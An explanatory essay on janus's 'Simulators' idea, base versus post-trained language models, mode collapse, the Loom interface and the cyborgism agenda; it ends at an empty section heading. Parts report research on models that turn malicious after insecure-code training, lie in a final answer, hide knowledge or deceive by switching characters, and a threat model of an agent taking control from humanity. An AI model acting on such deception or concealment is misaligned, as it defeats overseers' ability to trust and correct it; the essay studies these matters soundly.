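# Janus, "Simulators" and the informal psychology of language models

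## Base models and the people who explored them

In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher janus, who also posts as repligate, began to study large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, by writing with them for hours a day. Janus became interested through GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year. Over the next three years janus came to describe such a model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. In the same period janus built Loom, an interface for steering a model, and with the researcher Nicholas Kees proposed "cyborgism", a way of using a model to extend one's own thinking. Others later applied similar methods to chat assistants, and some of them are informally known as model whisperers.

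Most of this work began with base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next token of text and not yet turned into assistants. Few people who use AI today have ever used one. Base models behave very differently from chatbots, and the ideas that grew up around them are hard to follow without knowing how these models work.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training runs the model over text that people have already written and adjusts the network so as to lower a quantity called the log-loss:

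L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

The formula penalises false confidence. If a phrase continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, a model that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, even though the answer it rates more likely is right most of the time. A well-trained base model should therefore spread its probability about as widely as the text itself varies. The formula has no term for truth, so if people usually get some fact wrong in a certain kind of document, the model that predicts the mistake has the lowest loss.

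To generate text, the user supplies an opening, called the prompt. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a rollout. In GPT-3, nothing marks where the user's words stop and the generated ones start, so a strange token drawn early becomes part of the context for everything after it. Two rollouts from the same prompt can therefore become entirely different stories. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Kees and janus give the example of a list of answers in which one wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely, because the text now looks like the work of someone who gets things wrong.

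Users can also adjust how random the draw is by changing the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and as T approaches 0 the program nearly always picks the most likely token. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. In the example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.49 bits to 1.23.

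### The same request to a base model and an assistant

OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which the prompt asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind: explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. InstructGPT, a version with further training, began "People went to the moon". Fortune (2022) used the same example to tell readers that GPT-3 could be very hard to direct.

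GPT-3's continuation is a sensible prediction. Text that opens with that sort of instruction may well be a worksheet, where the next line would be another instruction. To get an explanation from a base model, the user has to write the start of a document in which an explanation would come next, such as a page from a children's science book or a list of questions with a good answer under each. Prompts can also be quite indirect. Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a Python tutorial demonstrating the sort function.

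Post-training removes the need for such tricks. The procedure OpenAI described, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three steps. First, hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good responses to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then compared alternative outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

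The procedure also took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. OpenAI inferred that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI and janus largely agree on that point, but they disagree about how much the model loses. OpenAI worried that its models would do worse on some academic tests, and mixed a little of the original prediction training back in to prevent this. Kees and janus thought the loss was much larger, because they valued the range of things a base model can write, and post-training narrows that range.

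Reinforcement learning also changes what a model's probabilities represent. In a base model, they are estimates of how a text would continue. Reinforcement learning shifts them towards whatever earns reward, which may favour a single good answer where a base model would have given weight to twenty plausible ones. In the extreme case, which janus called mode collapse, the model concentrates on a few outputs where many would be plausible.

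Four OpenAI models recur in this literature:

| Model | Kind | Training after next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | base (the largest original GPT-3) | none |
| code-davinci-002 | base (later, trained on text and code) | none |
| text-davinci-002 | post-trained | imitation of human demonstrations and of top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | post-trained | reinforcement learning against a reward model |

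OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, despite the name, and disclosed this only some time after release. Anyone who compares davinci with text-davinci-002, as janus often did, is therefore comparing models that differ in their base as well as their post-training.

### From AI Dungeon to Anima

Most of what is known about the beginning comes from janus's account in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, written more than two years later. Janus first encountered GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, which they remember as the only public way to reach the model at the time. AI Dungeon was a text adventure that ran first on GPT-2 and then on GPT-3. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* notes that players could start from one of several ready-made worlds.

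Janus soon lost interest in the game itself. They dropped the turn-taking between player and narrator and let the model write mostly without interruption, stepping in to make small edits or regenerate a passage. For the first month or two the results were chaotic, with historical scenes turning into science fiction and horror. Janus noticed that the first output was usually far worse than the best of several, so they wrote a program that controlled many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Then OpenAI gave them access to its API, which lets programs query a model directly, and they built Loom. This intensive period lasted about six months.

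According to *Janus*, a half-joking wiki page, janus first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained and published open language models. Two other writers, the essayist Gwern Branwen and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, also spent long hours with GPT-3. All three complained that researchers underrated it by testing it as a question-answering machine.

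The main publications came out of Conjecture, a young company working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. "Simulators" appeared in September 2022 and argued that a model like GPT-3 is neither an agent nor a question-answering system. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), also by janus, followed on 8 November. Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most people came to think of a language model as a helpful assistant.

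*Cyborgism* came out in early 2023. Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, had coined the word. The post invited readers to a Discord server, and that year the agenda became part of two programmes that train newcomers to alignment research, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. janus was a mentor at SERI MATS. The camp's participants worked largely with code-davinci-002. They acknowledged that cyborgism and the simulator idea were still mostly theoretical speculation, though based on a good deal of hands-on practice, and the camp hoped to put them on somewhat firmer ground.

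Post-training gives chat models a persona, a stable character that recurs across conversations, so an account of what happens when a text could go anywhere explains less about them. In recent years janus has written mainly about the personalities of particular chat models and about their welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for the models. In 2025 janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima, a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco that studies the emergent properties of individual models and campaigns for developers to preserve old ones.

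### Psychology without opening the network

People in this circle call their work "model psychology" or "LLM psychology". It means inferring how a model works from its behaviour, without looking inside the network, and the term need not imply that a model has a mind. Interpretability research, by contrast, examines the numbers inside the network. It relates to this work roughly as neuroscience relates to psychology.

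Behaviour here includes the probabilities of likely tokens, which OpenAI's API reported along with the text. An experimenter who asked for a random number between 0 and 100 could therefore read off how strongly the model favoured each answer instead of counting thousands of replies. The long exploratory sessions provide much softer evidence than these quantitative measurements, because janus chose which continuations to keep, and the resulting text reflects their taste as well as the model's tendencies.

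Janus's own mistake about text-davinci-002 best illustrates what can go wrong. They had noticed that the model gave nearly the same reply every time to odd questions such as whether bugs are real, while davinci's replies varied widely. RLHF seemed the obvious cause, and they first titled the essay "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Several people then told them that the model had not been trained with RLHF. In the correction at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus admits to no longer remembering how the assumption became a certainty. They had discussed it with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had contradicted them. The model's behaviour had also made them more confident, because it was what they would have expected from reinforcement learning.

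OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had scored seven out of seven. This does not entirely rule out RLHF as the cause. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of the earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up the behavior by imitating them, but nobody outside the company could tell. The correction undermined the explanation but not the observation, and observations in this literature generally deserve more weight than explanations.

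### Who can still use a base model

Outsiders can no longer repeat the early observations because OpenAI has shut down the models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. The same page gives two dates for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 in a list of coding models and 4 January 2024 in a list of base models. Earlier outputs from the four models survive in screenshots and saved files.

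OpenAI did provide substitutes, davinci-002 and babbage-002, but they were different networks despite their names. On its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI warned that they had not been trained to follow instructions and steered most customers elsewhere. In 2023 it had already labelled the plain text-completion service "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models on it. OpenAI scheduled both substitutes for shutdown on 28 September 2026. By November it no longer listed them among its coming retirements, as one would expect if the shutdown went ahead.

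OpenAI never sold the base version of GPT-4 to the general public, but offered it to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks of AI. When janus described a test of how well the model could guess the author of a comment, they invited "anyone with gpt-4-base access" to replicate it, but very few people had that access.

Outsiders with suitable hardware can still run base models whose weights were published, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. No company can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Researchers can use these models to test general claims about base models fairly, but not to settle a claim about davinci in particular. Text collected since the end of 2022 also contains a good deal of chatbot output, so a newer base model trained on it may start writing like an assistant even without post-training.

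## Simulator and simulacrum: the 2022 argument and the dispute over it

Janus wrote "Simulators" because the terms AI safety researchers had for advanced AI did not fit GPT-3. Most of those terms predated the model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and tools, which do one specific job. Much of the field's worry was about agents, which choose their actions to achieve a goal. Machine learning researchers also spoke of behaviour cloning, or training a system to copy a demonstrator. Janus argued that users could get GPT to act like any of these, but that none of them described what it was.

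### Why the old categories failed

The most important comparison was with an agent. GPT-3 could write a villain who made and pursued plans, but it would just as readily write the detective who foiled them, and both characters disappeared when the scene ended. Gwern Branwen had said that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. Janus thought there was no evidence for even this agent behind the roles. An agent that cared about predicting text would presumably steer towards text that is easy to predict. It might also try to improve itself or avoid being switched off, but GPT's training doesn't reward any of these behaviours.

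An oracle should try to give true answers, but log-loss does not directly reward truth. Janus also blamed the oracle picture for the question-and-answer tests that underrated GPT-3. These tests end after one answer, but a base model can take its own output as input for hundreds of pages. Tools do jobs and genies follow instructions, but these are only a small part of what people do in writing, and so only a small part of what GPT can continue.

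Behaviour cloning came closest to describing GPT, and janus granted that GPT is a case of it. But they objected to the idea of a copy, because most prompts that get coherent text out of GPT never appeared in its training data. A user can describe a person, a room and a problem that nobody has put together before, and the model will continue the text. In janus's view, training had copied something more like the rules by which text unfolds, which also cover situations nobody has written about.

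One of janus's examples in "Simulators" was wrong. To show that a predictive model can outdo the behaviour it learned from, janus said that the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions in games and control tasks, had matched the best methods after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run it on random data replied that it reached only 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. The general point may still hold for text.

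### The argument

Janus's positive case comes down to four premises.

1. Log-loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of text. The average loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the phrase that continues with "yes" 70% of the time, the entropy is 0.61, so 0.78 of the overconfident model's loss of 1.39 is penalty. Only the right probabilities bring the penalty to zero.
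2. Sampling in a loop makes the text evolve. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a model got all of these right, its rollouts would be statistically indistinguishable from real text.
3. Training never scores the consequences of the model's own output. The training text already exists, and a prediction about one token cannot change the token that follows.
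4. The same model will animate characters with opposed goals, sometimes in the same scene.

Janus distinguished the thing that training shapes, called the simulator, from the things that seem to have goals, called simulacra. Goals and beliefs belong to the simulacra, which can include non-human things such as a storm in a story.

Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, people attribute the failure to the student, because another student can pass under the same laws. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT may show only that the prompt set up a character who gets the answer wrong. Janus acknowledged that the comparison isn't exact. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, whereas a prompt may be two lines long, so most of what the character "knows" has to come from the network.

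Janus named one consequence the prediction orthogonality thesis, after Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. In a footnote, Janus added the condition that the model must actually be aligned to the prediction objective. Training selects for good predictions, but a network could in principle make good predictions while developing some other aim, in which case the thesis might fail.

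If competence belongs to the simulacrum, as the argument held, a test score measures a model together with a prompt, and a better prompt should raise it. People could already test this in 2022, and Janus cited several such results for GPT-3. The Python-style prompt for sorting lists, which had no worked examples, made accuracy five times as high. Reordering the worked examples in a prompt raised accuracy on some benchmarks by up to 30%. These results were not strong evidence for simulators in particular, since anyone who thinks context matters would expect them, but they did show that many published scores had underestimated GPT-3.

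### Predictors and hashes

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, later wrote a review there calling the essay's core thesis wrong. He defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying those changes step by step. He doubted that GPT works this way, drawing on an argument in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023).

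The argument uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short, scrambled string. Computing a text's hash is easy, but recovering the text (the pre-image) from its hash is practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its pre-image. The page's author had the texts first, hashed them, and then put each hash before its text. To predict the page from left to right, a model would have to work out each pre-image from its hash. Re-enacting the author's thoughts would not help, because the author never solved that problem. Habryka thought that much of what GPT does with arithmetic or geography questions is likewise direct problem-solving and not simulation of whoever wrote the text.

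Yudkowsky meant the hash example to show that predicting people can take more intelligence than being one of them. He did not think GPT-4 could break hashes. An actress who correctly guesses a character's mistakes and performs them is not as error-prone as the character. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators.

Several readers replied that this objection was aimed at a claim janus had not made. In Charlie Steiner's version, the simulation is the sampling of text, its state is the text so far, and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. On this view, the thesis does not require a small replica of the Earth, or of the author, inside the network. Another reader distinguished simulation from emulation. This reader called a traditional weather model emulation because it divides the atmosphere into cells and computes the physics in each,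 and compared GPT instead to DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from past weather how conditions usually develop. However, few scientists use the two words this way, and janus had quoted a definition of simulation as imitating "the operation of a real-world process or system over time", so Habryka's reading was a natural one.

Habryka then asked what the simulator claim still meant on such a weak reading. The chess program AlphaZero would also count as a simulator, since it plays games forwards move by move. Steiner answered that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, would not continue like Carlsen. AlphaZero's training favours the best move, whereas a predictor's training favours the move that the particular player would make.

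I think this answer is right, but it leaves only a modest claim, which describes how the text behaves and almost nothing about the computation behind each token. Janus later wrote that the essay consists mostly of "obvious and uncontroversial things", though it gave people words for them. Habryka's more lasting complaint was about what readers had inferred. Some had concluded that a base model could not be aware of its own situation, or that models could never exceed human performance because they only simulate humans. Others thought scaling models up was safe, since it would only produce more faithful simulations. None of this follows from the argument. Under prediction orthogonality, a simulacrum's power is limited by the power of the model, not by that of the people who wrote the training text, so janus and Yudkowsky agree on this point.

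The title of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* has a similar problem. Critics pointed out that the essay's examples concern the training task, which does not settle what kind of thing the trained network is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses neuroscience to make the same distinction. The theory of predictive coding holds that the brain also organises itself by predicting its next sensory input, yet few people would call a brain a mere predictor.

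### Whether the training objective is myopic

Habryka suggested that GPT's behaviour had less to do with simulation than with training being myopic, or short-sighted, because it scores one token at a time. Others replied that the training was not myopic at all. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), which janus posted and GPT-4 mostly wrote from a human's ideas, distinguishes three meanings of the word.

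GPT's training does not encourage myopia in the sense of computing nothing about the future, because predicting a good chess move requires working out the replies to it. Nor is GPT quite myopic in the sense of optimizing only the accuracy of its next token. When the network processes a token, it stores intermediate results that later positions can look up, and training adjusts those results to help with the later predictions as well. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably just "is".

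Finally, training could ignore the effects of the model's output on what comes next. Here the premise in "Simulators" holds. Caspar Oesterheld explained the difference with a toy model that must predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁:

y = f(x),  ẑ₁ = g₁(y),  ẑ₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

Both predictions use the shared component f. If f is too small to do both perfectly, training may reduce its accuracy on z₁ to improve its accuracy on z₂. But g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not the predicted ẑ₁, so shifting ẑ₁ toward values that would make z₂ easier to predict does not reduce the error on z₂.

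*How LLMs are and are not myopic* also describes training four ordinary models and four in which later predictions were blocked from shaping earlier computation. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking reduced performance only a little in the smallest model and more in the larger ones, but the paper gives no figures and warns against treating this as strong evidence.

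In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a discussion with the LessWrong user dxu, Habryka noted that human writers have learned to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray because they have suffered the consequences. A model that has only predicted other people's text has had no such feedback and will make the same mistake every time.

The premise weakens once the training data includes text written by language models, because the model's predictions are then no longer independent of the text it learns from. The premise fails completely with reinforcement learning.

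### What survives post-training

Reinforcement learning scores whole responses, so the consequences of an early word now count. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers often add a penalty for departing from its original probabilities. The best possible policy then gives a response x the probability

π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. In a comment on "Simulators", janus pointed out that with β = 1 this is equivalent to Bayesian conditioning. The result is still a simulator, one that has taken the reward as evidence about what kind of text it is in. But Anthropic had used a weight of about 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01. With β = 1 the better one ends up about 1% more likely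 than the other. With β = 0.001 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a simulator could lose its variety and end in mode collapse.

Even so, people kept applying the idea to chat models, focusing on one character. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the RLHF Book quotes, wrote in January 2023 that a model punished for simulating bad characters "only ever simulates one character", the helpful assistant. Later that year, *Role play with large language models*, published in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, illustrated the idea with a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, but it has not committed to one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The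 conversation has narrowed the possible characters without selecting one.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asked what the assistant character was supposed to be in the first place. In 2021 Anthropic researchers had prompted a base model with sample conversations between people and a helpful, honest and harmless AI. No such AI existed, so the model had little to go on beyond a manner of speaking. Later models could fill the gap with what people had since written about ChatGPT and other chatbots. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people also start with thin descriptions of themselves, such as "I'm polite", and work out over time what they mean. Developers have also since written much more detailed specifications of the character.

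Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, present the most developed version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit janus among others. On their account, a model learns many personas during its original training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest predicting the effects of further training by asking what sort of character would give the responses being trained.

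Their best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the user's prompt asked for insecure code. That makes sense if the model is learning about a character, since sabotaging someone's program is malicious and following an instruction is not. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that becomes stronger after this sort of training, and adjusting it increases or reduces the bad behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it existed before post-training.

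Most of these findings came before the persona selection model, so the theory explains them more than it predicted them. It also accommodates exceptions easily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model concluded in its reasoning that it does, told the user that it does not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing. They may be right, but if every inhuman response counts as a poor performance of a human-like character, very little could count against the theory.

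They are more cautious about whether the Assistant explains everything. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin flip would choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and the model had to continue the user's message. In one version, it chose the outcome leading to the task it likes 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, its base model gave the two outcomes nearly equal chances. A pure simulator of users should have done the same. Either the Assistant's preferences leak into other characters or the network has acquired preferences of its own, and the experiment cannot show which.

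Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could deceive people without playing a deceptive character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know about them, so studying either character's honesty would miss the deception, which comes from the switch.

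Although reinforcement learning grew a great deal during 2025, Marks and colleagues did not find that their model had become a worse guide to how assistants behave. In an April 2026 post of admittedly subjective observations, however, nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas seemed to be growing less coherent.

Janus had raised a further difficulty in a 2025 comment on *the void*. Their example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for being hostile to some users. If a later base model had read about Sydney and tended to imitate it, and its developers penalised every mention of the name, Janus expected the model to keep the knowledge and learn to hide it, and perhaps to learn that assistants hide things. The persona would look fine even though the training had made matters worse. They thought it better to train a model to acknowledge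 Sydney's influence and differ from it openly.

This was a thought experiment, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doubted that such influences matter much. He expected later training to overwhelm any preferences among personas left by the original text. There is now some evidence that it does not overwhelm them entirely. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's original training text and found that the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

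## Loom and cyborgism: steering a base model by selection

Training changes which characters a model tends to produce. Loom leaves the network alone and lets a person steer the text by choosing among continuations. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user writes an opening and asks the model for N continuations.
2. They read the continuations side by side and keep one.
3. They edit it if necessary, often adding only a word or the first half of a sentence.
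4. They pick a point to branch from again, usually within a paragraph, and return to the first step.

Loom saves every continuation, including rejected ones, as a branch of a tree, and the user can return to any branch and continue from there. Janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling means drawing samples and discarding those that fail some test, and here the test is the user's judgement.

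Branches can separate very quickly. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first surviving text from coloom, a newer tool of the same kind, running on the base version of GPT-4. The opening described a human and a machine sitting at a loom. The most likely next token, "working", had a probability of about 15%, and the top five together had only about 36%. One continuation began with "working" and turned into a love story. The other began with "as", which had a probability of about 2%, and told of a boy whose loom grows into a computer.

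Some points in a text are much better for branching than others. Halfway through a famous name, the model may give a single token more than 99% probability, and any other token would probably produce nonsense. *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), a paper about a GPT-3 writing tool with a similar tree, describes a solution called adaptive branching. The program draws different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. A near-certain token passes the threshold by itself, so the text continues without branching, but when the probability is spread over several tokens, the program opens several branches.

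### How Loom grew out of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own page for trying out GPT-3 showed one continuation at a time, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*. Janus could press a retry button and wait about 15 seconds for another. They often wanted to continue two or three of the results, so they saved the alternatives in linked Google documents. When those multiplied, they copied the text into a branching diagram. Their program for running many copies of the game let them compare continuations but did not store the tree of alternatives. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, on Gwern Branwen's website, also proposed using the tree that the game hid from players. It noted that showing every branch would mean paying for a lot of text that might never be read.

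Around this time, a character in one of janus's stories interrupted a fight to explain how reality was woven, and mentioned a "Loom of Time". Janus branched the story and steered another character into asking about the loom. One branch contained an operating manual for the device, which described its interface and gave principles for its operator. Janus later built Loom.

Janus already wanted an interface that saved branches, and they don't say that GPT-3 invented the tool. They believe the manual could only have appeared because their choices had been bringing the story closer to their own thoughts. They had selected for some revelation about their problem, and GPT-3 produced it as a manual within a story, neither of which they had planned.

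In *Cyborgism*, janus reports that N ranged from under 5 on average to over 100, depending on how hard it was to get something good enough. Their largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. GPT-3 could read far less than 300 pages at once, so much of the consistency across that branch had to come from janus's choices. *Multiversal views* reports that users found it surprisingly easy to maintain consistency, because the current scene usually implies much of what came before, and users can discard continuations that contradict the rest.

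### The arithmetic of curation

A user can steer a base model without writing anything, by choosing among the continuations it generates. Choosing one of N continuations supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, so one choice from 8 supplies up to 3 bits. Twenty such choices supply up to 60 bits, enough to pick out one path from about a billion billion.

These are upper limits. If seven of the eight continuations are gibberish, anyone would choose the eighth, so the choice reveals almost nothing about the person who made it. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* applies the same reasoning to a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four images contributed less than 20 bits, about the same limit as for the eight-word prompt. With the other adjustments, the total came to less than 65 bits. In principle, fewer than 30 choices among four images could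 specify the whole picture, but in practice many choices served to reject malformed images. GPT-3's users had a similar problem, since a choice made to avoid nonsense could do less to direct the plot.

Selection can also make a rare feature look common. If a feature appears in a fraction p of continuations, the chance of finding it in at least one of N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

| How often the feature appears | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 30 | N = 100 |
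|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of continuations | 34% | 57% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of continuations | 4% | 8% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% of continuations | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% | 10% |

Suppose that in 10% of continuations a character suspects they are in a simulation, and that the user generates eight continuations at each step and picks one with this suspicion whenever it appears. Over 20 passages, the suspicion will turn up about 11 times, compared with about twice if the user had chosen at random. The real number would probably be higher, because each passage the user picks becomes part of the next prompt and makes similar passages more likely.

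A curated text is therefore evidence about the selector as well as the model. Janus reports that characters in their stories kept working out that they were in a simulation. This shows that GPT-3 could write such scenes, but not how often it would have done so for someone with other interests. A complete Loom tree would be better evidence because it keeps the rejected branches, so they can be counted. *CoAuthor* (2022) collected similar records on a larger scale, from 1,445 sessions in which 63 writers accepted, dismissed and edited GPT-3's suggestions.

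### The case for cyborgism

When Kees and janus published *Cyborgism*, OpenAI had recently described a plan in which AI systems would take over more and more alignment research while people mostly supervised. Kees and janus thought this was dangerous, and also a poor use of base models. A base model lacks four things that an autonomous research assistant needs, and they argued that each lack could be useful if a person did the steering:

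| What a base model lacks | Why an autonomous assistant needs it | How a human can use the lack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | to work towards a result | the text will go wherever the user takes it |
| Long-term coherence | to finish a long task without losing the thread | the user can clear the context and get a fresh attempt |
| Grounding in reality | to know the date and the current facts | the model will take on any role or impossible premise |
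| Robustness | to avoid bad outputs | varied outputs include some unusually good ones |

The safety argument is that these four things are also the missing pieces of a powerful autonomous agent. Kees and janus expected that, unless people coordinated to prevent it, such an agent would eventually take control of the future from humanity. Anyone who supplies the pieces, even to help with alignment research, brings that outcome closer. A system that only follows orders does not avoid the problem, because it needs nearly all the same skills and differs mainly in waiting for the next order. A system that only answers questions is not much better, since a good answer may require breaking a problem into parts and following a long chain of reasoning.

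Kees and janus wanted the human to supply the goals and the judgement. They defined a cyborg as a person and a model thinking together, with only the person's preferences directing the thinking. They also wanted researchers to get enough practice to predict roughly where a prompt would lead.

A separate argument concerns variance. Suppose the quality of each model's outputs follows a bell curve, and a tuned model averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, while a base model averages 4 with a standard deviation of 3. The tuned model does better on a typical attempt. But the best of eight attempts is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 6.4 for the tuned model and 8.3 for the base model.

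This advantage depends on the user recognising the best attempt. A reader can usually tell which paragraph of a story is liveliest, and an odd turn in the plot may improve the story. In alignment research, a subtly wrong argument can look as good as a sound one, so generating more attempts gives the user more chances to pick one that is persuasive but wrong. I think this is a bigger problem for cyborgism than the quality of GPT-3's writing, because a better model does not necessarily make its user a better judge.

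### Failure modes and objections

Kees and janus named three ways the agenda could fail. The simplest was that it might not speed up alignment research enough to matter. They admitted that much of the evidence for the agenda was "anecdotal" and that people might spend their time building tools nobody needed.

Cyborgism might also advance AI capabilities directly, because the easiest way to make a system more useful is often to make it more of an agent. Kees and janus compared this to designing a missile. Better aim and a better shape help only so much when the wind is unpredictable, so the obvious next step is to let the missile steer itself. They also expected people to be tempted to record a cyborg's decisions and train a model to make them. Loom makes this rather easy, because a saved choice of one continuation over seven others is the same kind of data that OpenAI's labelers produced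 for training reward models. Janus even listed training on human feedback among the improvements they wanted to try, so cyborgism was close to the approach it opposed from the beginning.

Finally, researchers working to make AI more powerful could use the same tools. This worried Kees and janus most. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, then keeping code private if necessary, and abandoning the project if the risk became too great. They recognised that more useful tools would be harder to contain.

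Readers of the post questioned whether the human would stay in control. One thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they are part of. The reply was that answering this was critical to the project. Loom lets the user reject any paragraph, but the model generates the options, and a user who reads its prose for hours may start to want different things. *Multiversal views* describes a milder version of the problem. When generating text was easy and editing it was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote.

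Another reader warned that people could become so immersed that a character's remarks hurt, especially when they hadn't slept enough. Janus had also felt immersed, but found that seeing several continuations at once made each one feel more arbitrary and less like something a person had said.

There was also an objection about speed, based on Amdahl's law. If a model can take over a fraction p of the work, and does that part instantly, the whole job gets faster by at most

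S = 1/(1 − p)

Automating half the work can at most double its speed, and automating 90% can make it at most ten times as fast. In Loom the human's share stays large, because someone who generates eight 100-word continuations reads 800 words to keep 100. The reader who raised the objection would have been very surprised by even a 50% improvement in research speed. Another reader pointed out that the same limit restricts the damage a badly directed cyborg could do.

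Janus's own experience does little to answer the objection. They used GPT-3 to draft posts from outlines, criticise ideas in the voices of simulated researchers and generate comment sections for unpublished essays, but wrote that it had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak. They valued what they had learned about models much more. The long sessions had led to the simulator idea, and janus had written in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, about two years before it became widely known. These benefits support long interaction as a way of studying models, but they do not show that Loom speeds up other research.

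### From the 2023 programmes to coloom

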